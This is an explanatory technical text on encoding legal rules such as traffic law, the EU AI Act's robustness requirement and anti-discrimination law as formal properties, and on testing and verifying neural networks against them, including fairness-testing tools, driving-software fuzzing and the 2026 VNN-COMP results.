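In temporal logic, a speed limit can be written as G(speed ≤ limit), where G means "always". A right-of-way rule can be written as G(other car has priority → (¬enter junction U other car has cleared it)), where → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020. Their rule on following distance, slightly simplified, is:

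G(same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O[0,c](other car cut in) → gap ≥ d)

The third condition gives a driver c seconds to restore the gap after another car has cut in. The safe distance d comes from physics:

d = vT + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car in front, a and b are the rates at which the two cars can brake, and T is the reaction time. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts braking, and the second is its braking distance. The third is the braking distance of the car in front, which adds to the room available. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind one travelling at 25, both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is half a second, then d is about 32 metres.

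The margin of a temporal formula is the smallest margin over time for "at every moment" and the largest for "at some moment". If the gap minus d is 6, 2, −1 and 3 metres at four successive moments, the margin for the whole drive is −1 and the drive breaks the rule. If another car cut in less than c seconds before the third moment, the exception covers that moment and the drive complies.

The input for testing such a rule is a traffic situation that unfolds as the network steers and other people drive, rather than a single set of sensor readings. A checker therefore needs a model of how the vehicles move as well as the network.

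### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act gives no formula for robustness. Article 15(5) requires, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and it names adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act makes some of its ethical principles legally binding for high-risk systems, and robustness is one of them.

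The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products, such as machinery, that already have their own EU safety laws.

To test a network against Article 15, an engineer has to choose nearly every part of a robustness property: the distance measure, the radius r, the inputs at which the decision must stay constant, and the acceptable share of failures, if any. The Article does not establish whether the running example's radius of 0.15 at (0.6, 0.6) is appropriate. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which may eventually provide some of these values.

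*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's treatment of risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a concept from safety regulation. If courts read "appropriate" in that way, the required radius would depend on how much must be sacrificed for extra robustness. One sacrifice is accuracy on unaltered inputs, which the same Article also requires.

### What the formulas leave out

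Laws often use vague terms, of which "appropriate" is an extreme case. Terms such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" let a judge fit the law to the circumstances, but a formula needs a number. In the following-distance rule, increasing the reaction time T from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds raises the distance d from 32 metres to 62, so whoever chooses T is making a legal decision, perhaps without realising it.

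Justifications are also hard to encode. Selecting 30% of one group and 40% of another can be lawful if the test that caused the difference measures something the job requires. The network's inputs don't include the evidence about the job needed to decide this.

The individual property can miss discrimination because other inputs can act as proxies for the protected attribute. A network that does not receive the applicant's sex always passes the flip test, even if it relies heavily on inputs that correlate with sex. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed a flip test on race. A group property can detect such proxies, but it also flags differences that have a legitimate explanation.

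Flipping one attribute can also produce records of people who do not exist. The census data used in Sun and colleagues' example record family relationships such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex of a married man gives a woman recorded as a husband, which hardly occurs in the data. In the German credit data, another common test set, sex and marital status share a single attribute, and one of its values covers divorced, separated and married women, so sex cannot be cleanly flipped on its own. A stricter precondition can exclude impossible combinations, but we would still not know whether a woman with the same ability would have had the same salary and career history as the man she is compared with.

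These gaps weaken a proof of compliance much more than they weaken a counterexample. A network that passes the flip test may still discriminate through a proxy. But if a network approves one of two realistic applications that differ only in sex and refuses the other, the existence of proxies is no defence. For open terms, a search for breaches should use the most lenient number that anyone could defend, and a proof of compliance should use the strictest. If defensible reaction times run from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, then in the example above a gap of 25 metres is too short and a gap of 70 metres is long enough, whatever reaction time is chosen. Only gaps between 32 and 62 metres need a judge. Whether breaches on a tiny share of inputs still matter legally is a separate question, which becomes pressing once a guarantee allows some.

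### Generating properties from plain language

Writing a property by hand takes expertise and is error-prone, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a request in plain English, such as whether an image classifier would still recognise a bird if its beak were hidden. A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the action ("remove"). An object detector then finds the beak in the given photograph. A program turns its position into a property about those pixels, and an existing verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. For tabular data, such as credit applications, a fixed list that matches names to columns replaces the detector.

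They tested the first step with two language models and checked the results by hand. The ranges for bird photographs cover two ways of instructing the model:

| Data | Language model | Object or attribute correct | Action correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Gemini 3 Flash | 85–95% | 95–98% |
| Bird photographs | GPT 5 Mini | 95–98% | 95–98% |
| German credit data | Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 98% |
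| German credit data | GPT 5 Mini | 98% | 100% |

Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The best single configuration succeeded in 55% of cases and the worst in 23%. At least one of the four configurations was right in 83% of cases, but someone has to identify which one. The system therefore shows the user the region it found and continues only if the user approves it. Without this check, a misplaced box would lead to a valid proof about the wrong pixels, because the verifier cannot detect the error.

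The high scores on credit data are for a narrow task. The instructions to the language model list seven numerical attributes, including age but not sex, and three actions: increase, decrease and change. The answer has no field for a number, so it can't record the age limit in Elboher and colleagues' motivating example, "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50". When they translate that sentence by hand, they suggest the constraint that age is at most 50, which wrongly includes applicants who are exactly 50. The sentence also doesn't specify whether an applicant's other details stay fixed while the age varies.

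Their method must start from a specific photograph or applicant, so each property it generates covers variations of that one case. Individual fairness, as defined above, is a global property because it covers every applicant. Elboher and colleagues set global properties aside as computationally difficult.

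## Searching for discriminatory decisions and traffic violations

One pair of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute but get different decisions is enough to show that a model violates individual fairness. Since 2017, researchers have built programs that find thousands of such pairs. Below, each applicant in such a pair counts as a hit.

Most of the experiments use the same three datasets:

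- Adult holds US census records with 13 attributes each, 32,561 of them for training. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- German credit holds 1,000 bank customers with 20 attributes each. The network predicts whether they are good or bad credit risks.
- Bank marketing holds 45,000 customers of a Portuguese bank with 16 attributes each. The network predicts who will sign up for a term deposit.

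### Testing at random

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced the simplest of these programs, Themis. It invents an applicant by drawing every attribute at random from its possible values. It then runs the software on this applicant and on copies that differ only in the protected attributes, and records a hit if any copy gets a different decision. The share of hits estimates the violation rate. Themis stops when the margin of error falls below a limit that the user sets:

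margin of error = z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of hits so far, n is the number of applicants drawn, and z depends on the confidence required (2.58 for 99%). In the loan example, everyone who asks for more than half the maximum is a hit, so p is about 0.5. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 660 applicants. The formula is unreliable when hits are rare. If Themis has found none, p and the calculated margin of error are both 0, so the program stops at its preset minimum sample.

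Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 decision programs, 12 of which used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these 12 was a decision tree trained on Adult to treat the sexes equally. Its rates of favourable decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the sex altered the decision for 11.27% of applicants. The tree must have favoured men in some cases and women in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the group rates. Changing the race altered 38.4% of its decisions.

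Smaller differences in these results mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the share of applicants affected by a flip is never smaller than the gap between the groups. Several of their measured pairs break this rule, such as a share of 1.13% with a gap of 2.10%, so the estimates can be off by about a percentage point.

### Searching around each hit

Random testing is slow when few applicants are hits. For a neural network trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, found that only 0.35% of random applicants were. Their program, Aequitas, relies on the fact that most small changes leave a decision as it was, so the neighbours of a hit are often hits too. It works in two phases, a global search and then a local one:

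1. Draw random applicants, as Themis does, and keep the hits.
2. Starting from a hit, pick an unprotected attribute and raise or lower it by one unit.
3. Try every value of the protected attribute on the changed applicant, and record a hit if the decision varies.
4. After a hit, make the same attribute and direction slightly more likely to be picked again. After a miss, make that direction less likely.
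5. Repeat from step 2 with the changed applicant.

In the loan example, suppose the global search finds a request for 0.70 of the maximum and one unit is 0.01. The local search then moves to 0.69 or 0.71, both hits, and can find more anywhere between 0.51 and 1.

On the neural network, Aequitas raised the share of discriminatory inputs among those it generated to 2.9% and cut the time needed to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs from 6,157 seconds to 208. On a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) designed to be fair, the share rose from 3.45% to 70.3%. The 70.3% reflects how well Aequitas searches, since Udeshi and colleagues estimated by uniform sampling that only about 3.9% of the classifier's inputs were discriminatory.

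### Following the gradient for two applicants

A gradient search for unfairness needs a margin that measures how close a pair of applicants is to receiving different decisions. If the network approves both, the margin can be the smaller of their two outputs. The decisions differ once that output drops below 0 while the other stays at 0 or above.

Suppose an applicant in the loan example has x2 = 1 and asks for 0.3 of the maximum. The network outputs 0.2 for this applicant and 0.8 for an otherwise identical applicant with x2 = 0, so it approves both. The gradient shows that a larger request lowers the smaller output. Raising the request in steps of 0.1 lowers that output to 0.1, then 0, then −0.1. At a request of 0.6, the network rejects the first applicant and approves the second, whose output is now 1.1.

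ADF, short for Adversarial Discrimination Finder, is the best-known program of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe its steps:

1. Take a record from the dataset and try every other value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, the record is a hit.
2. Otherwise, pick the copy whose output differs most from the original's and compute the gradient of the loss for both.
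3. Find the unprotected attributes whose gradients have the same sign for both, and move each by one unit in the direction that raises the loss. Clip any value that leaves its permitted range.
4. Return to the check in step 1, for up to ten rounds.
5. Around each hit, change attributes that have little effect on the output, so that the two decisions are likely to stay different.

Step 3 pushes both applicants towards the point where the decision changes, so that one might cross it before the other. In the loan example, a larger request hurts one applicant and helps the other, so the signs disagree. ADF would therefore leave the request at 0.3 and find nothing from that starting point. With a dozen or more attributes, it is more likely that the signs agree for at least one.

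ADF was still much faster than earlier programs. The table shows how many seconds each program took to find 1,000 hits on three networks. Symbolic Generation, from 2019, approximates the network near an input with a decision tree and uses a solver to find inputs that follow other branches.

| Data and protected attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 158 | 2,128 | 79 |
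| German credit, sex | 156 | 477 | 103 |
| Bank marketing, age | 191 | 522 | 107 |

Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. *MAFT* (2024) instead estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) still uses random testing, with a version of Themis, to find discriminatory inputs for neural networks.

### Asking a solver

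A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Unlike a random or gradient search, it can also prove that no such values exist. To use a solver here, engineers write the network and the definition of a discriminatory pair as constraints.

The easier version of the search starts from one real person. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) keeps the person's unprotected attributes fixed and uses a solver to search for protected ones that reverse the decision. It found them for 29.8% of test customers in German credit, 41.2% of people in a law school dataset and 89.4% in a newer version of Adult. The last figure is high partly because five attributes (age, marital status, race, native country and sex) could change at once, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025)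 also checks given inputs, by combining ordinary runs of the network with a solver.

Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, covers all possible applicants. A solver running directly on the whole problem managed to settle only one of their 25 networks in 30 hours, so Fairify first makes the problem smaller:

1. Divide the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, calculate the highest value that the sum inside each ReLU can take. If it is never positive, the ReLU always gives 0 in that box, so remove it.
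3. Give the solver two copies of the reduced network. Require the inputs to match in every unprotected attribute and differ in the protected one, and the decisions to be opposite.
4. If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, also remove ReLUs that merely appear inactive in 1,000 simulated runs, and try for another 100 seconds.
5. Continue with other boxes until 30 minutes have passed.

Step 2 leaves the network's decisions in the box unchanged, but step 4 may change them. A proof obtained after step 4 applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using in place of the original. A counterexample found after step 4 may also be valid for the original network, but confirming this requires running it on that network.

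Fairify found a violation in 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes. With an hour and smaller boxes, it found violations in three of the remaining six. It proved none of the 25 fair over the whole input space. The next table gives the share of boxes in the half-hour runs for which Fairify either found a counterexample or showed that none existed.

| Data | Networks | Violation found | Boxes settled, range | Boxes settled, median |
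|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 7 | 3.14–100% | 24.7% |
| German credit | 5 | 4 | 1.49–100% | 13.4% |
| Adult | 12 | 8 | 0–4.63% | 0.06% |

For one German credit network, Fairify reached a verdict on all 201 boxes and found violations in only two, so an engineer could concentrate on those. On Adult, it left more than 95% of the boxes undecided for every network. The Adult results therefore show that most of these networks discriminate, but they give little information about which inputs are free of discrimination.

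### How much a tally of hits reveals

The number of hits depends heavily on where a search starts. For Adult with sex as the protected attribute, Zhang and colleagues report 47,644 distinct hits for ADF and 2,930 for Aequitas. Both programs generated 1,000 variations around each hit from the global phase, but ADF began with 334 such hits and Aequitas with 37. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Aequitas generating more duplicates, but by their counts about 77% of ADF's inputs and 85% of Aequitas's were distinct, so duplicates explain little of the gap on this network.

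Distinct hits can also be nearly the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ADF starts with a census record that is not a hit and turns it into one by changing five attributes, including weekly working hours, which go from 40 to 41. The local phase then lowers the hours back to 40 and records a second hit, which represents the same fault in the network as the first.

Some of the inputs found describe people who are unlikely to exist. In one of Fairify's counterexamples, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. ADF's example also changes the native country from "missing", stored as 100, to country number 39, because 39 is the highest valid code. Changing a value by one makes sense for working hours but not for countries or occupations, where neighbouring codes can stand for unrelated things.

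Galhotra and colleagues warned of such unrealistic people in 2017, and *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods with full access to a network still often fail to produce natural examples. LIMI, a later program listed in that paper, uses a generative network to make the examples more realistic. For some of the programs it tests, *Fairness Invariants* also updates attributes that depend on the protected one, so "husband" could become "wife" when the sex changes.

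An implausible counterexample still disproves fairness over all possible inputs, but it is weak evidence that the network has harmed anyone. FETA's counterexamples are stronger evidence because their unprotected attributes come from a real person, although the solver may still return an unlikely combination of protected attributes.

A tally also leaves out whatever the search missed. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) uses datasets whose attributes allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10^15 distinct inputs. ADF generated at most 700,285 inputs for any network, which would cover less than 8% of the smallest of these spaces and less than a billionth of the largest. The hits from a local search can't be scaled up to estimate the total number, because the search is designed to stay near hits it has already found.

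### Retraining on the hits

Engineers can add the violating inputs to the training data and retrain the network, but they must first decide the right answer for each one. FETA gives the altered person the outcome recorded for the real one, so the network learns to treat the two alike. If the recorded outcome resulted from discrimination, the network learns to give that outcome to both.

Adding too many artificial examples also makes the training data less representative of the real population, so Aequitas adds them in growing batches and stops when the estimated violation rate no longer falls. Across six classifiers, the rate fell by an average of 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues retrained with only 5% of the discriminatory inputs that ADF found, and the rate fell by an average of 57.2% across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

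| Program | Data and protected attributes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Adult, sex | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| ADF | Adult, sex | 3.14% | 1.65% |
| ADF | German credit, age | 27.93% | 12.05% |
| ADF | Bank marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.19% |
| FETA | German credit, several | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| FETA | Newer Adult, five | 89.4% | 15.3% |

The rows for Aequitas and ADF give the share of randomly generated applicants who are hits, and the rows for FETA give the share of real people in the test data who are hits. All of these networks still discriminate after retraining. Accuracy fell slightly in FETA's experiments, from 76.7% to 75.7% on German credit and from 81.6% to 80.0% on the newer Adult data.

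To remove the remaining violations, Mohammadi and colleagues run the network on every combination of protected attributes for each applicant and return the majority decision, so people who differ only in those attributes always get the same answer. Together with retraining, this gave 75.3% accuracy on German credit and 79.5% on the newer Adult data. Networks trained without the protected attributes, which also pass the flip test automatically, reached 70.3% and 78.9%.

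How engineers use hits in retraining may also affect discrimination through proxies, which the flip test misses. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares removing training records whose decision flips with adding new records. It measures unfairness by calculating the regions of inputs that each network accepts, rather than by running another search. With suitable training, unfairness fell by an average of 65.4%, while a standard measure of how well the network ranks people fell by less than 1%. The networks trained on added records also relied much less on proxies for race. Shuffling the race column in the training data often reduced direct discrimination by a similar amount but did not have this effect.

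### Fuzzing driving software

Testing driving software against traffic law requires searching through whole scenarios. A scenario can be a list of numbers that sets where other vehicles start, how fast they travel, and when they brake or change lanes. A simulator runs the scenario with the driving software in control, and the recorded drive gets a margin for each rule written in temporal logic. A small positive margin means the drive nearly broke the rule.

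Simulators usually provide no gradient, so researchers use a fuzzer, a program that tests software on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. A fuzzer guided by the margin works like this:

1. Run a set of random scenarios and compute the rule's margin for each.
2. Keep the scenarios with the lowest margins.
3. Make new scenarios by slightly changing their numbers or by combining parts of two.
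4. Run the new scenarios, and repeat from step 2 until a margin is negative or time runs out.

Suppose the margin for the following-distance rule is 6 metres when another car cuts in 45 metres ahead, and 2 metres when it cuts in 40 metres ahead. The fuzzer keeps the second scenario and tries 35 metres, where the margin is −1 metre and the software breaks the rule. A test that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have given the first two drives the same result, so the fuzzer would have had no basis for moving the cut-in closer.

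The choice of units can affect the search when a rule combines different quantities. If a drive satisfies a distance condition by 3 metres and a speed condition by 2 metres per second, the smaller number is 2, so the fuzzer works on the speed condition. In kilometres per hour, the same speed margin is 7.2, so the smaller number is 3 and the fuzzer works on the distance condition. The units do not affect whether a drive breaks the rule, but they may affect how quickly the fuzzer finds a violation.

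*LawBreaker* (2022) applied fuzzing to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found violations of 14 Chinese traffic laws. Some violations, including those of rules on traffic lights and warning signals, led to accidents in the simulator, but violations of the rules on turn signals did not. The newer of the two versions tested, Apollo 6.0, broke more laws and had more accidents than version 5.0. The fuzzer found a violation of one traffic-light provision only in version 6.0, though version 5.0 may also break it in scenarios the fuzzer never tried.

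The car can break several laws at once, as it did in one scenario by violating Articles 44 and 47, so the number of laws broken is not a count of separate faults. A violation also does not show which part of the software is at fault. Apollo combines neural networks with conventional code, so an engineer still has to trace whether the car misread the scene or chose the wrong manoeuvre.

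## Proving that no violating input exists

When a search finds no violation, engineers can use a verifier to try to prove that none exists. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when some input violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds.

The table of four cases for the running example was a complete verification done by hand. In each case the network is a linear formula, and a standard technique called linear programming quickly finds its lowest output. But an aircraft network can have up to 2^300 cases, too many to check one by one. Practical verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

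### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violating input is easy to check, by running the network on it once, and that deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as every other problem whose proposed answers are easy to check.

To show this, they translated a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The translation works as follows:

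1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x.
2. For each clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, compute y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)). This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false.
3. Add up the values of y. With n clauses, define a bad output as a sum of exactly n.

For example, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 only when a and b are false and c is true. The network has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

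One gap remains, because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. With every input at 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, even in a formula that has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 by requiring

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number (here unrelated to any tolerated fraction). But the expression lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes nothing. Requiring it to equal ε would work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

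*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs this construction and shows that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer. The easier half of the original proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers are short, and the proof set no limit on their length. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies that limit, so the theorem still holds.

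NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program guessed the states of ReLUs one at a time and backtracked when a guess led to a contradiction. It never had to hold more than 69 guesses at once, out of 300 ReLUs. It was still slow. Checking one property on 41 aircraft networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million guesses, and the program ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, the best verifier needed about two seconds for many of the aircraft proofs.

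The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses the 3-SAT translation to test programs for bugs. One set of problems encodes 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and the organisers know in advance which half of the formulas have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs got all 100 right in 2026.

### Bounding a whole region at once

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed on a whole region of inputs. Take the running example on the box where x1 lies between 0.75 and 1 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.75. The simplest version keeps one interval for each unit:

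1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. Neither sum is ever negative, so the ReLUs leave both intervals unchanged.
3. The output is 0.5 minus the first ReLU plus the second, so it is at least 0.5 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.25.

The rule requires an output of at least 0, so this bound doesn't show whether any input violates it. The bound is loose because it combines the highest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at (1, 0.75), with the lowest value of the second, which occurs at (0.75, 0.75), and no single input produces both.

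Keeping formulas instead of numbers avoids this loss. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so the output is

0.5 − (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 1.5 − 2·x2

Since x2 is at most 0.75, the output is at least 0. Three lines of arithmetic have proved the rule for infinitely many inputs.

### When a ReLU can be in either state

On a larger box, some ReLUs may be active for some inputs and inactive for others, so no single linear formula is exact. Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.75. This box contains no violating input either, because the violation set lies above x2 = 0.75. But x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 0.75 and x1 − x2 from −0.75 to 1, so both ReLUs can be active or inactive, depending on the input.

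A verifier can enclose an undecided ReLU between two straight lines, which researchers call a linear relaxation. If the sum z inside the ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the bend at 0. To bound the output from below, the verifier uses the upper line for the first ReLU, which the network subtracts, and the lower line for the second, which it adds:

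N(x1, x2) ≥ 0.5 − (3/7)·(x1 + x2) + α·(x1 − x2)

The lowest value of the right-hand side on the box depends strongly on the slope α. With α = 0 it is −0.25, which is no better than plain intervals. With α = 1 it is about −0.57, and with the best choice, α = 3/7, it is about −0.14. The true minimum is 0, so even the best relaxation fails to prove a property that holds. This shows that bound propagation on its own, though sound, is not complete.

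### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound makes up for this by splitting a problem that the bounds cannot decide into smaller ones and bounding each in turn. One way is to cut up the box of inputs. Cutting the box above at x1 = 0.5, then the undecided part at x1 = 0.75, then what is left at x2 = 0.5, produces four pieces:

| x1 | x2 | Lower bound on the output | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.25 | intervals |
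| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 | intervals |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | intervals |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | linear formula, as above |

All four bounds are at least 0, so the property holds on the whole box.

The other way is to split on a neuron, treating each state of a chosen ReLU as a separate case. If the first ReLU is inactive, the output is 0.5 plus a nonnegative number. If it is active, the output is 1.5 − x1 − x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). Replacing the last term with x1 − x2, its lower line at α = 1, again gives the lower bound 1.5 − 2·x2, which is at least 0 on the box. The second ReLU therefore does not need a split.

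If the property fails, the procedure finds a counterexample. On the full input square, it reaches the case with both ReLUs active, where 1.5 − 2·x2 falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, splitting on neurons always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Splitting on inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks. For an image with 150,528 inputs, halving each input's range once would produce 2^150,528 boxes.

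In the input-splitting example, the best available bound for the undecided piece rises with each split, from −0.14 to −0.10, then −0.06, then 0. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern when splitting on neurons. Its program splits on several ReLUs at once, jumping ahead to where it predicts the bound will turn positive, and makes a correction if the prediction is wrong. On 500 image problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. The predictions can be wrong because the bound sometimes falls after a split, when the verifier chooses new slopes for its relaxations. On one of five networks, more than a quarter of the sequences of splits contained such a fall.

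### The 2026 competition

The strongest verifier in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes by following a gradient, as an attack tunes an input. The β stands for extra parameters that account for each split's conditions, such as "this ReLU is active", in the bounds. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so graphics processors can run it quickly.

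In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, each with a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an unanswered problem scored 0. A guess therefore raises a program's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being correct. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best program on each set received 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows the top five programs and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry.

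| Place | Program | Proved to hold | Counterexample found | Share solved | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 | 665.3 |

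SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent and then bound propagation, but never splits a problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Ordinary attacks already find violations well in most cases, and the more complex methods help mainly with proving the properties that hold.

The penalties also cover missing or invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers correctly, but 86 penalties brought its total score on them below zero. Vibecheck had no penalties, which is striking because a team at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

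The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Problem set | Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 186 | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |

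In some of the VGG-16 problems, only a few pixels can change, so most ReLUs stay in a fixed state. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use operations, such as multiplying internal values together, that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems (6.2%) without a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues give no overall share of timeouts, but they do report a larger experiment on six image classifiers whose training had aimed to make them easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5.0%, and on 14.3% for the worst of the six networks. The competition took 60 problems from this experiment, including 18 of the timeouts, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

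The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven ranked programs and 2,699 problems in its main track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN solved 95.4% of them. Seven sets of problems, including the vision transformers, moved into the main track from a secondary one in 2026, so the lower share that year does not mean that verifiers got worse. The share that α,β-CROWN solved rose from 64.5% to 80.0% on the CIFAR-100 classifiers and fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.5%, on the vision transformers.

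The competition does not yet require proofs that others can check, so a "holds" answer stands unless another program refutes it. On the vision transformer problems, a program called ACT answered "holds" 200 times out of 200 and received full marks, although it came tenth overall. ACT may have proved all 200, but a program that always answered "holds" would have scored the same, because the creators of that set had removed most problems for which an attack found a counterexample. The organisers eventually aim to require checkable proofs. For now, they also include a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed that set, and their program received its only penalty on it.

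### Contradictory answers and rounding

A proof treats inputs and weights as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. The competition used to allow for this by accepting counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, but this changes the problem. In the running example, the property holds on the box with x2 between 0.5 and 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1, 0.7501) counts as part of the box, and its output is −0.0002. One program could therefore correctly prove the property on the original box while another submitted this point as a valid counterexample on the slightly larger one.

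In 2025, two verifiers gave contradictory answers to the same problems and both earned points. On 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV answered "holds" 190 times and α,β-CROWN submitted 29 counterexamples, so they contradicted each other at least 19 times. Neither received a penalty under the main scoring. When Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for the violation, NNV received 19 penalties and fell from first place to last on that set. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be why it answered "holds" so often.

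Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed software environment, and the counterexample can overturn a "holds" answer only if the output breaks the rule without any tolerance. If the output falls short of breaking the rule by at most 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still earns its 10 points, but a rival that answered "holds" loses no points. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but only in this case.

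No scoring rule can remove the underlying problem, which occurs even in the running example. At (0.85, 0.75), the exact output is 0, which satisfies the property. A computer that evaluates the network's formula from left to right in standard 64-bit arithmetic gets about −0.0000000000000001, which violates it. If the computer evaluates the simplified formula 1.5 − 2·x2, it gets exactly 0. So although the proof for the box is correct, a program that implements the network violates the property inside that box.

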